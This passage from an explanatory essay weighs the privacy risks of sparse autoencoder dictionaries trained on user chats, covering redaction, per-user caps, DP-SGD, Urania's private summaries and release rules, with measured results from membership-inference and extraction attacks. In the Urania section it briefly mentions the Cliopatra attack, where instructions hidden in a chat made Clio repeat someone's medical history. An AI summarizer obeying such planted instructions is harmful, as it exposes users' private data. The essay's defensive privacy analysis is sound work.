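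*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) comes closer to measuring that. Researchers took Google's dictionaries for five layers of a Gemma model and continued training them on LMSYS-Chat-1M. This had a minor effect on the model's predictions, but the match between the refusal direction and its reconstruction rose from 0.86 to 0.98, where 1 means that they point the same way. Even with the reconstruction scaled to the best length, the share of the direction's squared length that it misses falls from about 26% to 4%.

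Results for other models are mixed. According to *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, dictionaries for the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B worked about as well on the chat versions, but those for the first Gemma 2B did not. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* also concludes that whether a dictionary transfers depends on the model and on how developers fine-tuned it.

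A team can therefore start with public documents, test the dictionary on chats, and add a small amount of chat data only if the test reveals a gap that matters for its project. Synthetic chats might fill the gap, but none of these studies tried them. One danger, suggested by Garg's work on demographic probes, is that the dictionary could devote features to the habits of the model that wrote the chats.

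### Preparing the conversations

If a project does need real chats, it can redact them first. How well this works depends on what the redaction program has to find. Goodfire's probe had to find only four kinds of detail. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) set a much broader task in *Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o mark anything private about the user in about 250,000 queries, then tested whether models small enough to run on the user's own device could do the same.

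The best of these models correctly judged whether a query disclosed something private 87.6% of the time, but its F1 for finding the exact phrases was only 74.3%. GPT-4o's labels served as the correct answers, so private details that both it and the model missed don't lower the scores. The task also excluded details about people with no clear connection to the user, so a landlord's complaint about a tenant would probably go undetected.

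In *Planting and Mitigating Memorized Content in Predictive-Text Language Models*, Downey, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested how such gaps affect memorization. They wrote 50 sensitive sentences that pointed to someone indirectly, such as a politician's admission about winning a run-off with help from corporate connections. They planted each sentence between 32 and 256 times in the training text of a predictive-text model. A program that replaced names, dates and numbers protected the sensitive ending of only two of the 50.

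The researchers had designed the sentences to get past the program, so it should do better on ordinary messages. But the word "dialysis" would get past it in the same way. Redaction is still worth doing, because a leak is less harmful without a name attached. It takes little computing, but placeholders such as "NAME_1" can end up with features of their own. Replacing real names with invented ones avoids this and makes it hard for a reader to tell which names the program missed.

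In the same study, the models did not memorize sentences that appeared eight times or fewer, so a team can reduce memorization by removing repeated text. For a dictionary, it would have to look for repeated text within conversations, because 300 different letters can all end with the same signature. It could search for strings that one user repeats and keep a single copy of each. It could also leave saved profiles out of the training text, which would remove the most likely source of a personal feature with almost no downside.

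*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) shows how much removing duplicates can achieve. The attacker has a few texts by a particular person and tries to find out whether a model trained on anything else that person wrote. They compare the probabilities that the fine-tuned model and the original model assign to those texts. Against a model with 125 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.88 on Enron emails, 0.66 on news sites (treating each site as a person) and 0.56 on Reddit comments.

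About 11% of the news articles were exact copies of others from the same site. Removing the copies lowered the AUC from 0.66 to 0.59. The Enron and Reddit data had no duplicates, so repetition can't be the only cause. People also repeat themselves in small ways. When the researchers inserted the same five tokens into every article from a site, the AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.69.

Limiting each person's contribution worked much better. For test users whose documents all shared a ten-token string, cutting the number of documents per user from 100 to five lowered the attack's AUC from 0.77 to almost 0.5. Stopping training early helped little, because on news data the attack reached 95% of its final strength in the first 5% of training.

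A cap on conversations per user removes more data than one might expect. According to the figures in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, about 95% of WildChat's 2.6 million users have one conversation each, which accounts for about 2.5 million of the 4.7 million conversations. The other 130,000 users wrote the remaining 2.2 million. Keeping at most five conversations per user would remove at least 1.5 million, or about a third of the dataset, while affecting no more than 5% of users. Much of the removed text would be fiction by a few heavy users, so the dictionary might also represent everyone else better.

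To cap how many conversations each person contributes, a team has to know which conversations belong to the same person. A chatbot company has this information, but someone who downloads LMSYS-Chat-1M doesn't, because the dataset omits user identifiers. Omitting them makes it harder to link a person's chats, which also makes the cap harder to enforce.

### Adding noise during training

Redaction and caps reduce the risk by an unknown amount, whereas differential privacy sets a limit that holds for any attack. With a steering vector, a team can add noise once, to the finished average. A dictionary or a language model learns over thousands of steps, so the team has to add noise at each one. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. At each step it draws about $B$ records at random and computes a gradient $\mathbf{g}_i$ for each, which gives the change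 in the weights that would reduce the loss on that record fastest. It then combines them as

$$\mathbf{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i}\mathbf{g}_i\,\min\left(1,\frac{C}{\|\mathbf{g}_i\|}\right) + \sigma C\,\mathbf{z}\right)$$

and uses $\mathbf{g}$ to adjust the weights. The formula clips any gradient longer than $C$ to that length, as PSA does with difference vectors. The vector $\mathbf{z}$ contains random numbers from a standard normal distribution, and $\sigma$ sets how much noise they add. Every step uses up some privacy, so longer training means a larger $\varepsilon$ unless the noise increases too.

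Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested clipping with and without noise. They fine-tuned four small models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether the model wrote that address or number next. The table gives the lowest number of copies at which they recovered at least half of these details.

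| Model | No protection | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, $\varepsilon = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma 1B | Never | Never | Never |

When noise was added, no details were recovered from any of the models, even at 50 copies. Clipping alone delayed extraction in two models but didn't prevent it. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, clipping had no effect because the test users' gradients were no larger than other users'.

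The guarantee of $\varepsilon = 5$ applied to single training examples. For a detail that appears in 50 examples, $\varepsilon$ can be as high as $50 \times 5 = 250$, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. The evidence of protection at 50 copies is therefore experimental and limited to the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried. They tested 80 details with 50 copies each, so the true recovery rate for one model could still be as high as about 4%.

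*User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* reports what private training cost on the Enron emails:

| $\varepsilon$ per email | Loss on unseen emails | AUC | People identified at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 2.43 | 0.88 | 4.4% |
| 32 | 2.67 | 0.68 | 10.3% |
| 8 | 2.71 | 0.67 | 8.8% |
| 2 | 2.77 | 0.65 | 8.8% |

Private training took 24 hours instead of an hour and a half, and the model predicted emails noticeably worse. After a third of one pass through the data, ordinary training had already overtaken the private model with $\varepsilon = 32$. The rise from 4.4% to 8.8% in the last column may be a difference of only three people, since the percentages are consistent with a test on 68, so it is weak evidence that private training made things worse for the most exposed people. The attack still partly worked because the guarantee covered each email, and most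 of these people had written many.

Researchers have also trained an entire language model this way. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model had shown some. But VaultGemma scored 11% on trivia questions, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma of the same size. The researchers compare its overall ability to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

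### What a private dictionary would require

Nobody appears to have published a sparse autoencoder trained with differential privacy. The related work on private sparse regression, which *A Knowledge Transfer Framework for Differentially Private Sparse Learning* (2019) reviews and extends, addresses a simpler problem. Regression only has to choose and weight a few inputs that are known in advance, while a sparse autoencoder also has to learn its dictionary of directions from people's data.

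The first difficulty is deciding what counts as one record. Dictionary training treats every token's activation as a separate example. Suppose DP-SGD guaranteed $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each token. Ines's message has about 40 tokens, so the guarantee for the whole message would be $\varepsilon = 4$. For a heavy user with 100,000 tokens, it would be $\varepsilon = 10{,}000$, which gives no useful protection.

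To protect people equally, the team would have to combine all of a user's gradients in each training step before clipping them. This requires knowing which user each activation came from, so the team couldn't use a shuffled file of activations without user labels. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports experiments that already applied this kind of guarantee to language models.

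The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. VaultGemma has about as many parameters as a dictionary with 65,536 features for Llama 3.3 70B. To keep the noise small compared with the gradients, its training used about 518,000 sequences, or 530 million tokens, at every step. Kissane and colleagues trained a whole dictionary on 400 million tokens. If each sequence stood for a different person, one batch would need more than twice as many people as the number of IP addresses LMSYS-Chat-1M was collected from. A dictionary is a much simpler network and might tolerate more noise, but nobody has measured how much.

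The protection for a single user would be substantial. Suppose a feature devoted to Ines would turn up by chance in one of every 1,000 dictionaries trained without her chats. With $\varepsilon = 2$ per user, including her chats could raise this to at most about 7 in 1,000, ignoring the small allowance $\delta$. For three people who share the same unusual text, the limit would be about 400 in 1,000, so small groups would get much less protection. The noise would also hide harmless subjects that only a few people discuss, and finding rare subjects is often why researchers want a dictionary.

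It would take less compute to train the dictionary on public documents and use DP-SGD only for a short final stage on chats, adjusting a small share of the weights. Noor and colleagues similarly trained small LoRA add-ons instead of whole models. Training the dictionary this way would protect only the people in the chats, which is acceptable if the documents really are public. It wouldn't protect anything the language model had memorized.

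### Summaries with a formal guarantee

The nearest thing to a private dictionary is part of Urania, Google's system for summarizing chats. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, group conversations with a private version of k-means, a method that assigns each vector to the nearest of a list of learned centres. This is like a dictionary in which every vector uses exactly one entry, always at the same strength. Urania then works as follows:

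1. It counts the conversations in each cluster, adds noise to the count and skips clusters that look too small.
2. A language model reads a sample of each remaining cluster's conversations and picks up to five keywords for each from a fixed list.
3. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common.
4. A language model writes the summary from those keywords alone.

In Urania, the model that writes the summary is never given a conversation, so instructions hidden in a chat can't make it repeat someone's medical history, as they did in the Cliopatra attack on Clio. Annamalai and colleagues attribute Urania's protection to the noise in both the clustering and the keyword counts. One unusual conversation could otherwise move a cluster's centre or, through the keyword counts, change the summary.

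Liu and colleagues ran Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M and compared its topics with those from a simplified copy of Clio. The totals below sum $\varepsilon$ over every stage, including the keyword list.

| Total $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor by which one conversation can change a probability | Topic overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 24 million | 0.72 |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 0.46 |
| 8 | 3,000 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 150 | 0.08 |

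Without any noise, the overlap was 0.91. As the privacy settings became stricter, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Settings that kept most of the topics therefore gave almost no formal protection, while settings with moderate protection lost nearly all of them. A language model judge chose Urania's summaries over the ordinary ones 62% to 70% of the time, but this is weak reassurance, because both kinds averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 for how well they described the conversations. The guarantee also covers only a single conversation, not everything a user has written.

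Google has since obtained a much stronger privacy guarantee by settling for less detailed results. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making images. Their total $\varepsilon$ was at most 0.04, so one conversation can change the probability of any result by only about 4%. They ended up with roughly 800 clusters, averaging about 2,500 conversations each, and dropped any cluster with fewer than 50.

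The format of the results can affect their usefulness more than the noise does. In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer specific questions about WildChat using only what each system had released. With Urania's summaries, it answered 6% to 7% correctly. With SHIP, which sorts conversations into categories and releases an artificial table with similar statistics, it answered 53% to 63% correctly. SHIP did best at the strictest setting, $\varepsilon = 1$, so noise was evidently not what limited its accuracy. The comparison may have favoured SHIP, because the researchers designed it for questions like these and its categories had the same three-level structure as the answer key.

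An interpretability team could borrow Urania's method for feature labels. One model would pick keywords for each passage, and another would write the label from noisy keyword counts. But Urania puts each conversation in only one cluster, while a message can activate thousands of features. Ines's 40-token message, with 121 active features on each token, could influence up to 4,840 labels, and the privacy loss from each would add up. The team would have to limit the number of labels she could influence to a few. Labels written from general keywords would also probably fail to describe features that respond to grammar or formatting.

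### Choosing what to publish

A simpler rule is to publish a feature only if it activates strongly on messages from a minimum number of different users, such as 50. The rule should count users rather than conversations, because one heavy user can supply hundreds of conversations. It should also ignore weak activations, since a feature might activate weakly for a thousand people and strongly for only one. The rule could still fail if one person has many accounts, because each account would count as a different user.

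This rule would block the pages most likely to expose someone, but researchers would lose many rare features. In Paulo and colleagues' larger dictionary, few of the features that fired 200 times or fewer would probably have fired on text from at least 50 people. The company also has to delete rejected features from the downloadable weights, because hiding a feature's page would leave its direction in the file.

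Replacing real passages protects even more people. The company can run public documents through the finished dictionary and display the passages that activate each feature most. For features that fire only in conversations, it can do the same with a large pool of synthetic chats. These chats should be written without reference to the feature labels. If a language model wrote them from the labels and a feature were wrongly labeled "ski resorts", the model would write about ski resorts, and visitors would see examples that seemed to confirm the mistake.

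A company can also filter out features, as Goodfire did for harmful content. A privacy filter should remove features that respond to one person's details, though these are much harder to check for automatically. It should keep features for names and email addresses in general, because they identify nobody and probes like Rakuten's may depend on them.

Removing a feature also doesn't remove the underlying information from the language model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, studied a Gemma chat model using a dictionary trained on web pages. When they switched off a feature related to evolution, the model still answered a biology question correctly with more than 99% confidence. It answered wrongly only when they set the feature to a large negative value. Frikha and colleagues did stop most leaks of email addresses, but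 they switched off a thousand features to do it. In both cases the information stayed in the model's weights, and anyone with them could run the model without the change.

Restricted access is a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. McGrath and colleagues offered safety researchers the unfiltered version of Goodfire's dictionaries on request. Developers could share example passages the same way, under an agreement that forbids copying them or trying to identify anyone. Fewer people would see Ines's message, but her privacy would depend on every one of them keeping the agreement.

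Before releasing weights, a company should also use canaries to test them for both membership inference and extraction. Noor and colleagues found that strong statistical signs of memorization didn't reliably identify which details an attacker could extract.

### A release decision for an invented dictionary

Suppose Ines's chatbot company trains a dictionary with 65,536 features on the chats of 100,000 users who agreed to research. The underlying language model is public. The company starts from a dictionary trained on web pages, redacts the chats, leaves out saved profiles and repeated text, and keeps at most five conversations per user. Conversations average 800 tokens, so it trains on up to 400 million tokens.

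The stored activations take up about 6.6 terabytes, at 8,192 numbers per token and two bytes per number. The company deletes them as soon as training ends and does not share them, because anyone with the public model could turn many of them back into text. If it needs them again, it will have to pay to run the model over the chats again.

The company doesn't publish users' messages. Its dashboard uses public documents and synthetic chats as example passages. A few staff can see real user passages for six months, and then the company deletes them.

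**Labels.** The company's own model writes labels from the passages on the dashboard, so these labels can't contain any user's words. For features that don't fire on any of those passages, the company allows labels based on real chats if the feature activates strongly in chats from at least 50 users, with no more than one passage taken from each user. A staff member reads every label based on chats before release. Features that don't meet the 50-user minimum stay unlabelled.

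**Weights.** The company writes messages for 400 invented people and adds those of a random 200 to the training data, where each person repeats one sentence in five conversations. This imitates the most repetitive user the cap allows. Suppose the membership test flags three of the 200 people included when set to flag two of the 200 left out, and nobody can extract any of the included people's details.

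That is a good result, but with no successes in 200 attempts, the true extraction rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 1,500 of the 100,000 users. To lower that limit to ten users, the company would need about 30,000 invented people. If each person's 40-token sentence appeared in five conversations, this would add only 6 million tokens, but so many similar records might change what the dictionary memorizes. The number of real users at risk should be much lower than the test's limit, because most never repeat a sentence in five conversations.

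The company should therefore compare the chat-trained dictionary with the web-trained one. If the web-trained dictionary does nearly as well at the company's intended task, the company can publish it and keep the other private. If the chat-trained dictionary is clearly better, the company can delete the features that come from fewer than 50 users and give the weights to outside researchers under an agreement. It would post the weights publicly only after those researchers had tried to attack them. A kidney clinic with 300 patients would do better to keep the weights private, because individuals are easier to identify in such a small group and merely being in the training data reveals an illness.

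If the company also wants to release a probe, it can train the probe on synthetic messages. If it builds a steering vector from real chats, it can add noise to the average before publishing the vector. Even with these measures, the company still needs a lawful basis for using the chats.

### What research would lose

Withholding the passages that activate a feature makes its label harder to check. When three models gave three unrelated labels to one Llama feature on Neuronpedia, a reader could judge between them only by looking at the text that had activated it. Examples from public documents and synthetic chats make much of this checking possible again, but they may miss behaviour that appears only with real users. A feature that seems to represent politeness in synthetic chats might respond mainly to people in distress in real ones, and outsiders would be unable to tell.

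Withholding weights has greater drawbacks. Without them, outside researchers can't measure what a feature does inside the model, test a dictionary on new text or repeat a result. They also can't check it for memorized personal details, so the public would have to rely on the company's own audit. A service that runs the dictionary on request would allow some of this work, but the company would see every experiment and could withdraw the service at any time.

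The refusal and unlearning studies described above show why downloadable weights matter. In the refusal study, researchers continued training Google's dictionaries at five layers. In part of the unlearning study, Farrell and colleagues used Google's dictionaries to change up to 50 features at a time while the model answered questions, which they could not have done with labels alone. But Google had trained those dictionaries on pretraining documents, so neither study needed published weights trained on users' chats.
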